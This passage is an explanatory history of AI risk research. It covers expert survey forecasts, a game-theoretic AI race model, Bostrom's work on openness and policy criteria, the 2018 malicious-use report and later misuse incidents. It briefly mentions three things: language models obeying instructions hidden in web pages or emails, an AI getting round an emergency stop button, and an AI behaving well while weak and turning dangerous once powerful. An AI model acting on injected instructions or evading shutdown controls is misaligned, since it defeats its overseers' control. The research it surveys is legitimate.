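Respondents' estimates of the danger from AI changed later than their estimates of AI timelines. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. In 2023 the median for human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was also 5% on the general version of the question. By December 2024 it had risen to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. The share of respondents who wanted more research on AI safety rose from 48% in 2016 to 72% in 2024. However, respondents were divided on which pace of AI development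 would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

These figures were already 21 months old when they were published. They probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the conferences and in the journal where AI Impacts finds the researchers it surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias in the other direction, because people who believe in a field's potential are more likely to work in it.

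The forecast date has moved earlier in every revision. This is some evidence of bias, because a group that used its information well would sometimes move its date later. Three revisions do not prove a lasting bias, and each round surveyed different people. Still, anyone who in 2017 planned around the 2061 date would have lost nineteen years of expected preparation time by the latest survey. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends using them as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis.

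## Papers on AI races, openness and the aims of public policy

In 2013, Bostrom and two colleagues published a mathematical model of how careful the builders of human-level AI would be. A year later, he warned in *Superintelligence* that competing projects might skimp on safety. After the book came out, he considered whether AI developers should share their work, and he and two other colleagues drew up criteria for judging public policy on superintelligence.

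### A model of an AI race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first true AI. FHI issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Carl Shulman worked on it as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

In the model, each team's *capability*, its skill at building AI, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster.

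Dropping every precaution gains a team only one point, so μ determines how much ability matters. A weak team can rarely catch a strong one by being reckless if μ is 10, but almost any team can if μ is 0.1.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' *enmity*. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds a successful AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

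Suppose there are two teams, everyone's capability is known, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the rival. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The rival therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), or chooses complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 0.7. If enmity is 0.5, its safety level rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 0.4. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe without losing.

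The more capable team wins in each case, as it would have if both teams had taken every precaution. The competition changes only how dangerous the winner's AI is. Both teams would gain from an agreement to be careful if each could trust the other to keep it.

Armstrong and colleagues state the formula without the algebra, and it gives the safest equilibrium but not the only one. Suppose enmity is again 0.5 and the rival takes no precautions. The leader then has to cut its safety level to about 0.3 to stay ahead, and neither team can gain by changing its choice alone. The probability of disaster is back at 0.7, as if the teams were bitter enemies. The rival's recklessness is an empty threat, because disaster would be certain if it won, but the rival is no worse off for being reckless as long as it loses. Lower enmity therefore reduces the danger only if the teams don't make threats like this.

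### Why more information can increase the danger

Armstrong and his colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. They thought the first was close to the real state of AI research, since organisations knew what money and knowledge they had but not how hard AI was to build.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If their safety levels are equal, each has a 50% chance of winning. If both levels are 0.8, a team that cuts its own by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, which adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to its expected payoff. The cut also makes its AI slightly more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Each team therefore has an incentive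 to keep cutting until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. In general, with n teams, enmity e and capabilities between 0 and μ, each team's safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Highest possible capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
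|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, disaster is least likely when the teams know nothing about capabilities. A team without this information sees little point in a small cut in safety, since it would change the result only if the two teams happened to be almost level. Once the capabilities are public, a team that is slightly behind knows exactly how much safety it must cut to overtake, and the leader has to respond. If the teams are bitter enemies and one leads by 0.05, the chance of disaster is then 95%.

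Private knowledge is instead dangerous because it can make weak teams reckless. A team that knows it is weak expects to win only if its rivals are even weaker, so it has little to lose by taking risks. If all the teams happen to be weak, a reckless team wins.

According to the paper's abstract, the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. But in the last row of the table, publishing everyone's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, an exception that Armstrong and his colleagues acknowledge later in the paper. Complete ignorance is safest throughout, but this result is of limited use to policymakers because teams can't easily forget what they know about themselves.

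More teams usually mean more danger, but this too has an exception. When each team knows only its own capability and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56% to 72% if μ is 1. If μ is 5, it lowers the probability from 3% to about 1.3%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

The researchers' most practical advice is to reduce enmity. Countries and companies could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge their projects. Funders could also favour approaches to AI in which recklessness brings little advantage. Secrecy about capabilities might sometimes help, but it could also destroy the trust needed for an agreement.

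### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and his colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Every team dislikes every other equally, information is either perfect or absent, and the teams go straight to the equilibrium rather than racing over time. In a longer race, a team could watch its rivals, make promises and punish those who broke them, so cooperation might be easier than in the model. It might also be harder if each small cut in safety precautions by one team led another to make its own.

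The model also treats safety only as a disadvantage in the race. In ordinary business, a product that doesn't do what its maker intended sells badly, and regulators can fine the maker or ban the product, so a reckless company may fall behind. The usual reply, based on the control problem, is that an AI might behave well while it was weak and become dangerous only once it was powerful, when it would be too late for customers or regulators to react. The model is therefore more plausible for the last stage of a race to superintelligence than for companies selling chatbots or cars.

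A less obvious assumption is that every team knows how dangerous its own AI is. A team that believes its AI is 90% safe when it is really 50% safe may accept a risk of disaster that is against its own interests. Reducing enmity between teams wouldn't correct this mistake, but better safety research might.

The percentages in the table are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity between AI companies on a scale from 0 to 1 or knows how much speed a company gains by dropping a safety test. The model is useful for showing that rational people who all fear a disaster could still make one likely, and what would have to change to prevent that.

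### The case for openness in the short run

The race model deals with knowledge of how capable each team is. A related question, whether developers should share the work itself, became topical in December 2015, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded the research laboratory OpenAI. Musk said the best protection against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group had a monopoly on its power.

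Bostrom examined this policy in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He finished a version in April 2016, and the journal *Global Policy* published the article in May 2017. He knew of no earlier academic work directly on the question. By "openness" he usually meant promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already did much of this, but a laboratory could go much further, for example by letting outsiders watch its meetings through always-on webcams.

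The short-run argument for openness is that sharing a program or an idea lets more people benefit at little extra cost, since one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. The effect of more openness would be small only because so much was already public.

Over a few years, openness could also affect how much new research companies do. A company that can't keep an idea to itself may earn less from it and invest less in research. But it might still profit from a head start while others copied the idea, or from selling services that the idea made more valuable. It might also attract better staff, since talented young researchers want to publish. Openness would also let laboratories avoid repeating one another's research.

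Bostrom therefore thought that a law forcing everyone to be open might speed up or slow down progress, but that a single laboratory's decision to be more open than was profitable would probably speed it up. He thought faster progress would do more good than harm for some time. Self-driving vehicles, for instance, might prevent many of the roughly 1.2 million road deaths each year. He made an exception for applications such as the code for autonomous weapons, but noted that most basic AI research isn't tied to one application.

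### Openness close to superintelligence

Bostrom worried mainly about the last stage before superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers will differ mostly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A developer with a small lead may be unable to take any precaution that requires time without losing that lead. If it needs six months to build and test a control system after the rest of its AI is finished, and a careless competitor is three months behind, it has to choose between safety and its lead. It faces the same choice if a safe AI would run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

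In the race model, this argument can be expressed as a lower μ, because openness makes the teams' capabilities more alike. With two bitter enemies whose capabilities are public, lowering μ from 2 to 1 raises the probability of disaster from 42% to 67%. But if openness also persuades each team that it would share in the other's success, it reduces their enmity, e. When capabilities are public, only the ratio of μ to e matters, so halving both leaves the probability at 42%. Openness therefore makes such a race more dangerous only if it narrows the gap between the teams proportionally more than it reduces their enmity.

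Bostrom discussed both effects but gave more weight to the narrower gap. He saw a case for being open early, while superintelligence was far away and current ideas would spread anyway, and switching to secrecy later. But he pointed out that a promise to share is credible only if developers can't take it back. Temporary openness therefore loses much of its appeal to people who fear a monopoly.

The best argument against him is the fear that a developer that kept its work secret to stay safely ahead might build a controllable superintelligence and then use it to rule everyone else. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described disagreement about openness within the AI safety community and said it was justified to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. Viktoriya Krakovna co-founded FLI, so she was not generally hostile to concerns about AI risk.

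Bostrom accepted that openness made such a monopoly less likely, but answered that it also made a *singleton* less likely. A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making body at the highest level can solve global coordination problems. It need not be a dictatorship, since many people could have a say in it. He feared what might happen without one if some new technology made destruction much easier than defence. If many independent groups could cheaply make a microorganism that would devastate the natural environment, one of them would probably release it eventually.

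The distinction is sound, but it doesn't remove the objection. A company that wins through secrecy has no obvious reason to create a singleton in which everyone has a say, and Bostrom offered no mechanism to make it do so. He recognised that the answer depends on a person's values. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might reasonably prefer a closer race, because getting some share of an enormous fortune would matter far more to them than getting a large share, whereas someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would care more about avoiding extinction.

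Openness might not even prevent a small group from taking control. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which building an AI requires several ideas. If it requires three, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one in the time available, the chance of finding all three is 0.1%. Ten researchers together have a 65% chance of finding each idea and a 28% chance of finding all three, so the group is 276 times as likely to succeed. If the first two ideas are public, the lone researcher has a 10% chance of success, against 65% for the group. Openness thus helps small groups if the decisive step is an idea, but favours governments and wealthy companies if it is computing power.

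Another argument for openness is that many roughly equal AI systems could keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted this, because developers who shared code might build systems with the same flaw, and a balance among AI systems would not necessarily protect people. He compared the situation to prehistory, when competition among many *Homo sapiens* did little to help the other human species that shared the planet with them.

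### Which information to share

Some of the benefits don't require developers to publish their code. Outsiders can be especially useful in safety work, because developers can more easily deceive themselves about how safe a system is than about how well it performs. Bostrom's conclusions therefore differ by type of information:

| What developers share | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, if it reveals little else |
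| Goals, values and who controls the project | Generally good, because it builds trust |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: it helps society prepare but may intensify a race |
| Source code, algorithms and scientific ideas | Good in the near term, but possibly dangerous close to superintelligence |
| Data | Similar to code, with privacy as an added concern |

Distinguishing between kinds of openness is more useful than a verdict for or against it, but the categories overlap. A safety method may reveal how a system works, and proof that the system is safe may also reveal what it can do. Bostrom qualified his support for sharing safety methods because of this problem, but did not suggest how a developer should decide in a doubtful case.

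### Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, which had started open, became more closed as its systems grew more powerful, as Bostrom had described. In 2019 it delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. These decisions also confirmed Bostrom's warning that people can't rely on openness that a developer is free to abandon.

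By 2025 and 2026 the dispute was mainly about *open-weight* models. A model's weights are the numbers set in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run and modify the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and described how it had trained the model. OpenAI released its own open-weight models that August.

Model weights don't fit neatly into Bostrom's categories. He expected computing power to remain scarce even if everybody had the same code, but a developer that releases weights gives others the product of the computing power used in training. The recipients still need their own computers to train the next model. Releasing weights therefore spreads the use of current AI much more than the ability to build future models, while publishing a training method does more to help competitors catch up.

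Supporters of open weights repeat Musk's argument about monopoly and Bostrom's point about outside scrutiny. Researchers can examine and change an open-weight model's internal workings, which they usually can't do with a model available only through a company's website. Opponents emphasise that users can remove a model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. Misuse, which Miles Brundage studied at FHI, is more prominent in this debate than it was in Bostrom's article.

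Competition between countries has also produced an argument for openness that Bostrom didn't develop. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government encouraged open-weight models partly because they could become global standards, and it wanted those standards to be American. On this view, releasing models helps a country win a race, whereas Bostrom feared it would make the race closer. Both could be right, since a release can increase a country's influence and also help its rivals.

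None of this settles Bostrom's main claim, which was about the final stages before superintelligence. Releasing an open-weight model takes away little of the leaders' time for safety work if its developers are well behind them. If those developers catch up, that time disappears, and a pause by a leader would achieve much less. His argument is therefore a weak reason to oppose releasing an older or less capable model, but a much stronger reason to oppose releasing the most capable model in the world.

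### Criteria for a public policy on superintelligence

Bostrom's article explained what to consider when deciding how much to share. In the December 2016 working paper *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn took up the broader question of what kind of future a government should aim for. They looked for desiderata, or desirable features, that would deserve more weight in policy for superintelligence than in ordinary policy. They intended the list for companies, investors and charities as well as governments.

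Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn considerably revised *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018). They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive this century, and they call their method a "vector field" approach. A vector field has an arrow at every point, each with a direction and a length. Here, each point stands for someone's present political position, and the arrow shows which way that person should move if superintelligence is coming. For example, a socialist and a libertarian might start far apart on economic equality, but both might have reason to care more about it than they do now.

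They sort their criteria into four groups. *Efficiency* is about the total benefit available and includes rapid progress, AI safety and avoiding disorder. It also includes "conditional stabilization", the ability to take drastic action if the world would otherwise face a catastrophe. If a superintelligence discovered a weapon that could destroy humanity and that anyone could build cheaply, preventing its use might require global surveillance or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge.

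*Allocation* is about who benefits. The paper gives the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would die if a superintelligence killed everyone. Because she shares the risk, it argues, fairness requires that she also share the benefit. The paper also argues that in a much richer world, generosity would take a smaller share of total wealth. In 2018, paying everyone on Earth $40,000 a year would have cost about $300 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. If that economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, the same payment would take 5% of it. In such a world, making sure that all rich people and countries gave something would be more important than making them very generous.

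The *population* criteria concern digital minds, computer programs that might have feelings or interests. One aim is to prevent people from mistreating them, since mistreatment inside a computer could go unnoticed and occur on an enormous scale. Another is to control how many are created. If digital minds could vote and be copied, a candidate could win an election by making a million copies of a supporter. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or accept that the rich could buy power.

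Finally, *process* concerns how people make decisions. Officials would need unusual wisdom and technical knowledge, an ability to act fast, and a willingness to revise familiar principles such as consent. If an AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, a person's agreement to a contract would prove little, and the law might require the person to have an AI adviser too. This group of criteria changed most after 2016. According to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary published online, its heading was originally "Mode" and it contained a single criterion, "Responsibility and wisdom".

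### Are the criteria neutral, and are they useful?

The reader who wrote the summary found the paper careful and reasonable but was unsure of its purpose. Bostrom and his co-authors called their list incomplete but did not estimate how much was missing or explain why they should draw it up so early. The reader guessed that Bostrom had simply written down the policy implications of his book as a starting point for a new research group. Bostrom and his co-authors could answer that they had promised only criteria for judging proposals, and had said that concrete proposals would need further work. Flynn and Dafoe later co-wrote one such proposal, the "Windfall Clause" of 2020, under which AI companies would commit in advance to sharing extraordinarily large profits.

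A harder problem is that the criteria conflict. Fast progress could save the lives of people who would otherwise die of old age, but it leaves less time for safety research. A body powerful enough to stop a doomsday weapon would also be powerful enough to oppress people, and the reader thought global surveillance seemed "terrible on the face of it". The paper mentions some of these tensions. It gives directions for policy but says little about how much of one good to give up for another, which is mostly what politicians argue about.

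The claim to neutrality is also only partly convincing. One criterion, "continuity", calls for a transition that doesn't needlessly concentrate wealth and power or reshuffle them among people. Most people might dislike having their property redistributed at random, but someone who has nothing, or who thinks the present distribution is unjust, has much less reason to want continuity. The paper concedes in a footnote that a random exchange of positions would, on average, benefit the poor at the expense of the elite, but replies that people who want to help the poor generally prefer reducing inequality to swapping a few poor people with the rich. This is a good reason to oppose a random reshuffle, but it doesn't show that a radical egalitarian should value continuity.

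A commenter on the summary doubted that law could control superintelligence at all. Inspectors might check that a laboratory had an emergency stop button without understanding that an AI could get round it, and the threat of prison would do little to deter people who expected either paradise or extinction within five years. If this is right, much of the paper is irrelevant. But the objection assumes that governments learn nothing and that nearly all developers are fanatics. The paper's call for technical understanding in government addresses the ignorance the commenter expects from inspectors.

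Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that members of the wider existential-risk movement use speculative ethics and talk of apocalypse to shape policy and research agendas, and that they call for safety while promoting the technologies they warn about. The desiderata fit part of this description, since they include both safe and speedy progress towards superintelligence. In their defence, the authors state openly that superintelligence is an assumption and invite sceptics to treat the paper as an intellectual exercise. The assumption can still influence an agenda if officials hear more about digital voters than about the problems of existing AI.

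Oxford's submission to REF 2021 lists both the article on openness and the revised paper on desiderata among the research behind FHI's influence, but this doesn't show that a government adopted a particular criterion, and there is little sign that officials did so. The paper on desiderata was useful mainly to researchers, because it connected Bostrom's philosophical concerns with questions that political scientists, economists and lawyers could study.

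## The workshop on bad actors and the report on malicious use

The work on races and openness was mainly about superintelligence. In February 2018, FHI researchers helped publish a long report on a more immediate danger, the harm people could do with AI systems that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers how to forecast, prevent and limit this harm. The report began with a workshop on "bad actors" that SAIRC held in Oxford a year earlier.

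This was an unusual subject for FHI. In *Superintelligence* the danger comes from the machine's own goals, while the report deals with machines that do what a malicious user wants. Brundage and his colleagues excluded accidents, mass unemployment and the kind of race between developers that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled. They thanked Bostrom for his help, but he was not among the 26 authors. Only the conclusion looks further ahead, to powerful AI systems with a "just add your own goals" property, which criminals or governments could direct at any target they liked.

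### Two days in Oxford and a year of drafting

Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, described the workshop's origin in *Navigating AI Safety*, a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast. Specialists were already worried about AI in hacking, drones and political manipulation, but each group knew mainly its own field. Avin and FHI's Miles Brundage wanted to find out what these dangers had in common. FHI had also listed misuse as one of four topics for Brundage's work when it hired him in 2016.

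The two men chaired the workshop on 19 and 20 February 2017. FHI and CSER organised it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The published list of 36 participants may be incomplete, because it omits Sebastian Farquhar, who took part according to FHI.

Seven of the 36 worked for companies that develop AI: Dario Amodei and Jack Clark at OpenAI, Victoria Krakovna, Ben Laurie and Jan Leike at DeepMind, Tim Hwang at Google and Katja Hofmann at Microsoft. Eight, including Leike, had posts at FHI. Others came from universities, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. FHI had also invited experts in counter-terrorism and law enforcement, but nobody on the list gave a police force or government department as an employer.

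On the first day, participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then split into groups to imagine attacks and possible defences. A smaller group returned on the second day and voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible. Brundage and Avin led the writing of a draft, which they sent to all the participants and to other experts.

Only 16 of the 26 authors are on the workshop's list. Those who joined later brought knowledge that the workshop had lacked. Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar, for example, worked at the security company Endgame and had studied how machine learning could help malicious software escape detection. Seven authors were at FHI. The group published the report on 20 February 2018, with support from an FLI grant. It admitted that its members still disagreed about many things.

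### From the properties of AI to new kinds of attack

Brundage and colleagues define malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Their argument begins with six properties of AI.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Dual use: the same technology can help or harm | Software that finds flaws in programs is useful to both defenders and attackers |
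| Efficiency and scale | One face recognition system can watch many cameras for much less than human watchers would cost |
| Performance beyond human ability | Programs beat the best players at chess and Go |
| Anonymity and psychological distance | An assassin with an autonomous weapon need not be present or look at the victim |
| Rapid spread | Researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks |
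| New vulnerabilities | A driverless car may misread a stop sign that someone has subtly altered |

They therefore expect three changes if nobody builds adequate defences. The first is that existing threats will expand, because more people will be able to carry out attacks, attack more often and choose more victims. Their main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal researches one person and writes a message to deceive them, rather than sending the same crude message to millions as in ordinary phishing.

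Suppose a tailored message takes an hour of skilled work costing $20 and fools one person in 20. The criminal then spends $400 per victim, so only people likely to lose more than that are worth attacking. If software writes equally good messages for 5 cents each, the cost per victim falls to $1, and almost everyone becomes worth attacking. There was already some evidence that this could work. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a program that wrote tweets to match each user's interests, and Avin recalled that about 30% of recipients clicked the link.

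Existing threats might also grow because distance makes violence easier. As evidence, Brundage and his colleagues cite the stress disorders of military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets and fire. This is fairly weak evidence because it shows that remote killing can be traumatic, but not how many more people would kill if a machine spared them the trauma.

AI would also introduce new threats. Some would depend on abilities that people lack, such as steering thousands of small drones at once or imitating almost anyone's voice. Others would exploit weaknesses in AI systems. For example, one trick could make many robots fail together if they run the same software.

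The last change is to the typical attack. Attackers have usually had to choose between a few careful attacks and many crude ones, and AI weakens this trade-off. Brundage and his colleagues therefore expected attacks to become more effective and more precisely targeted. They also expected attacks to become harder to trace and, as AI systems came into wider use, to exploit flaws in those systems more often.

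### Digital, physical and political security

The report applies this reasoning to three areas and illustrates each with short stories. Brundage and his colleagues present the stories as plausible rather than as definite forecasts.

In the story about digital security, Jackie manages a supposedly hack-proof security robot. An AI system works out from her online profile that she likes model trains. She sees an advertisement for a train set and asks for the brochure, which contains malicious software that steals her password for the robot. Because the attack targets Jackie, it can work even if the robot's software is as secure as its maker claims. AI does only part of the work, since a hired freelancer prepares the attack itself.

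In the story about physical security, a cleaning robot joins the identical robots at a ministry in Berlin. It sweeps and collects litter until it recognises the finance minister, then approaches her and explodes. Investigators trace it to a shop in Potsdam where someone paid cash, and have no further leads. The killer was never near the building, which shows how distance can protect an attacker.

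In the political story, the attacker is the state. Avinash, angry about corruption, writes long posts online and buys materials for a protest. A police officer arrests him at work because a "predictive civil disruption system" has marked him as a threat, and tells him he cannot argue with 99.9% accuracy. He could, because if the system wrongly marks one innocent person in a thousand, it will mark about 10,000 innocent people in a country of ten million. If there are only 100 real threats, about 99% of the people it marks will be innocent.

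The prospects for defence differed by area. Large companies could protect millions of computer users at once, as they already did with spam filters. No company could protect everyone who might face an armed drone, but governments could regulate the manufacturers, because a single company, DJI, had about 70% of the consumer drone market. Brundage and his colleagues thought people would be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking, and Avin said in the podcast that nobody can download a patch to everyone's psychology.

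### Four recommendations and the question of openness

Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
2. AI researchers should consider misuse when they choose projects, and warn others when they can foresee harm.
3. The field should adopt proven practices from areas such as computer security. One is "red teaming", in which a friendly team attacks an organisation's systems to find the weak points.
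4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including ethicists, businesses, national security experts and the general public.

The first two recommendations were meant to break a vicious circle. Policymakers who don't understand AI may regulate it badly, and researchers who fear bad regulation may avoid talking about misuse, which leaves policymakers no better informed. This is sensible, but the recommendations are so general that few people could object to them or tell whether anyone had followed them. Brundage and his colleagues said they wanted to draw attention to areas for research rather than make detailed proposals that might turn out to be unworkable.

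Their suggestions on openness were more controversial. Brundage and his colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results, as computer security researchers do when they give a company time to fix a flaw before they reveal it. They suggested studying several possible arrangements:

- Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it.
- A company could let customers use a system over the internet, under conditions it enforces, without giving them the code.
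- Trusted organisations could share dangerous results only with one another.

They also pointed out that openness is a matter of degree. A researcher can publish a vague description, an outline of the algorithm, or the full code with a trained model and instructions. Each step makes the work easier for both honest researchers and criminals to reproduce. Bostrom had worried mainly about openness when AI is close to superintelligence, but the danger of misuse gave developers a reason to consider secrecy much sooner.

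### Speculation, alarm and harm to science

A sceptic could call much of this speculation. Brundage and his colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, and their examples of AI in hacking came from researchers trying to improve security. In a government contest in 2016, the winning automated hacking system did poorly against human experts. Brundage and his colleagues replied that attackers had obvious reasons to use AI, that outsiders might not recognise an attack as AI's work, and that uncertainty was no excuse for waiting. That is a good argument for precautions that take little money or effort. But the forecast is hard to test, because they predicted the three changes only "absent the development of adequate defenses" and could credit the defences if an attack never came.

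The publicity was alarming. SiliconANGLE's *It's true, says new report* (2018) compared the future the report described to the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*, and Reason's *Countering the Threat of the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether booby-trapped robot vacuum cleaners were on the way. Journalists were not solely to blame, because the report's scenarios invited such headlines and the University of Cambridge titled its press release *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. In the release, CSER's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of the next five to ten years, and in May the University of Cambridge (2018) credited the report with forecasting rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade. The report was more cautious. It considered only technology plausible within five years, and said that nobody could confidently predict how the contest between attack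 and defence would turn out in the longer term.

The most substantial objection is that secrecy would harm science without stopping criminals. Other researchers need published methods to check results and build defences, while a determined government can steal what a laboratory withholds. Brundage and his colleagues conceded both points. They also warned that companies might use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and that export controls on encryption had been a poor precedent. Some workshop participants considered the concentration of power the biggest threat from AI, and a system that only one company controls would make that worse. Brundage and his colleagues replied that restrictions could be rare, that developers should explain them publicly, and that even imperfect ones could hinder less capable attackers. This is a reasonable defence of studying the question, which is all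 they asked for, but it doesn't settle who would decide which results were too dangerous.

### OpenAI's staged releases

OpenAI soon tried some of these ideas with GPT-2. It released only a small version when it announced the model in February 2019, then larger versions in May and August. It released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Clark, Amodei and Brundage helped write the February announcement. Brundage had moved from FHI to OpenAI in 2018. Like the 2018 report, the announcement cited biotechnology and computer security as fields where researchers already debated responsible publication.

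The report therefore very probably influenced the decision, though the same people might have made it anyway. Supporters and critics of the decision could both cite its results. OpenAI and its partners had time to study how convincing the model's text was, but two recent graduates built their own version of the full model before OpenAI released it. Some machine learning researchers accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work impossible to check.

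In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, its next model, only through an online service that it could monitor. This closely matched the idea of giving customers access without the code, but the report deserves less credit here because companies were already selling image recognition this way in 2018, and OpenAI also needed the income.

### The five-year outlook against events

Some of the predicted misuse had arrived by the time the five years ended in February 2023. In 2019 thieves reportedly used an imitation of a chief executive's voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender, although it was crude and he denied it almost immediately. A system much like the one in Avinash's story was already in use when the report came out. Within a week of publication, Human Rights Watch described a Chinese police system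 in Xinjiang that combined data on residents and picked out people for officers to investigate.

Fraud and hacking grew largely as expected, but the clearest evidence appeared after the five years, once language models had become good and widely available. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were impersonating senior American officials with AI-generated voice messages. That August, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. This fits the prediction that AI would let one person do work that once needed a team.

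In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusers since early 2024, and that they were mostly using AI to speed up old methods. A month later Anthropic described something closer to a new kind of attack. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. These reports are valuable because the companies can see how people use their services. But each company sees only its own users, not people who run open-weight models at home, and has an interest in appearing vigilant.

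Other threats took a different form. Armed drones became very important, but mainly in the war in Ukraine, where people flew most of them, and not as weapons for lone terrorists. Propagandists used AI to write posts and make fake videos, but the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no evidence that this had changed the results of the British or European elections of 2024. Attackers also found a simpler way to exploit AI systems than altering images, which was to hide instructions in web pages or emails. Language models sometimes followed these instructions.

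The most serious omission was sexual abuse. Face-swapped pornography spread online while Brundage and his colleagues were finishing their work, and they added a paragraph about it. They treated it as an early sign that people would stop trusting video, and did not discuss the harm to the women whose faces appeared in it. Making such material became one of the most common uses of the technology. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 1,286 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024.

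The scenarios for physical attacks were also mostly about robots and weapons, and did not include the advice a chatbot could give. In January 2025 police said that a man who had blown up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel had used ChatGPT in his planning. By May, Anthropic had tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. None of the report's scenarios involved such help, although one workshop participant worked for an organisation devoted to reducing biological risks.

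## From a volunteer research group to the Governance of AI Program

FHI's largest project on AI policy began with a group made up mostly of volunteers. In 2016 Carrick Flynn, FHI's research project manager, and Allan Dafoe, then teaching political science at Yale, set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group to help researchers and political actors "adopt the best possible strategy" for the development of AI. According to FHI, the group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers by the end of the year. That made it larger than FHI itself. The Governance of AI Program (GovAI) grew out of this group and SAIRC.

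### How the group became a program

Few people did this kind of work at the time. In an overview of funding, FHI's Sebastian Farquhar had found that research on AI strategy was growing slowly. To attract more people to the field, Miles Brundage then wrote a career guide for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice.

FHI also wanted a senior researcher to lead the work. In its review of 2016, it said it was recruiting "a leading international relations specialist" from a top American university. It did not name the specialist, but the description fits Dafoe. FHI also planned more research on what to do if advanced AI arrived unexpectedly soon. In the spring of 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt led a workshop on measures people could take quickly in that case.

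Dafoe is not among the researchers in FHI's update for April to June 2017, which FLI reposted on 6 July. The next update lists a research agenda, not yet public, among his recent work (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). FHI announced the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors, in its update for the last three months of the year. The slides for Dafoe's talk at the NIPS conference that December already included the program's web address.

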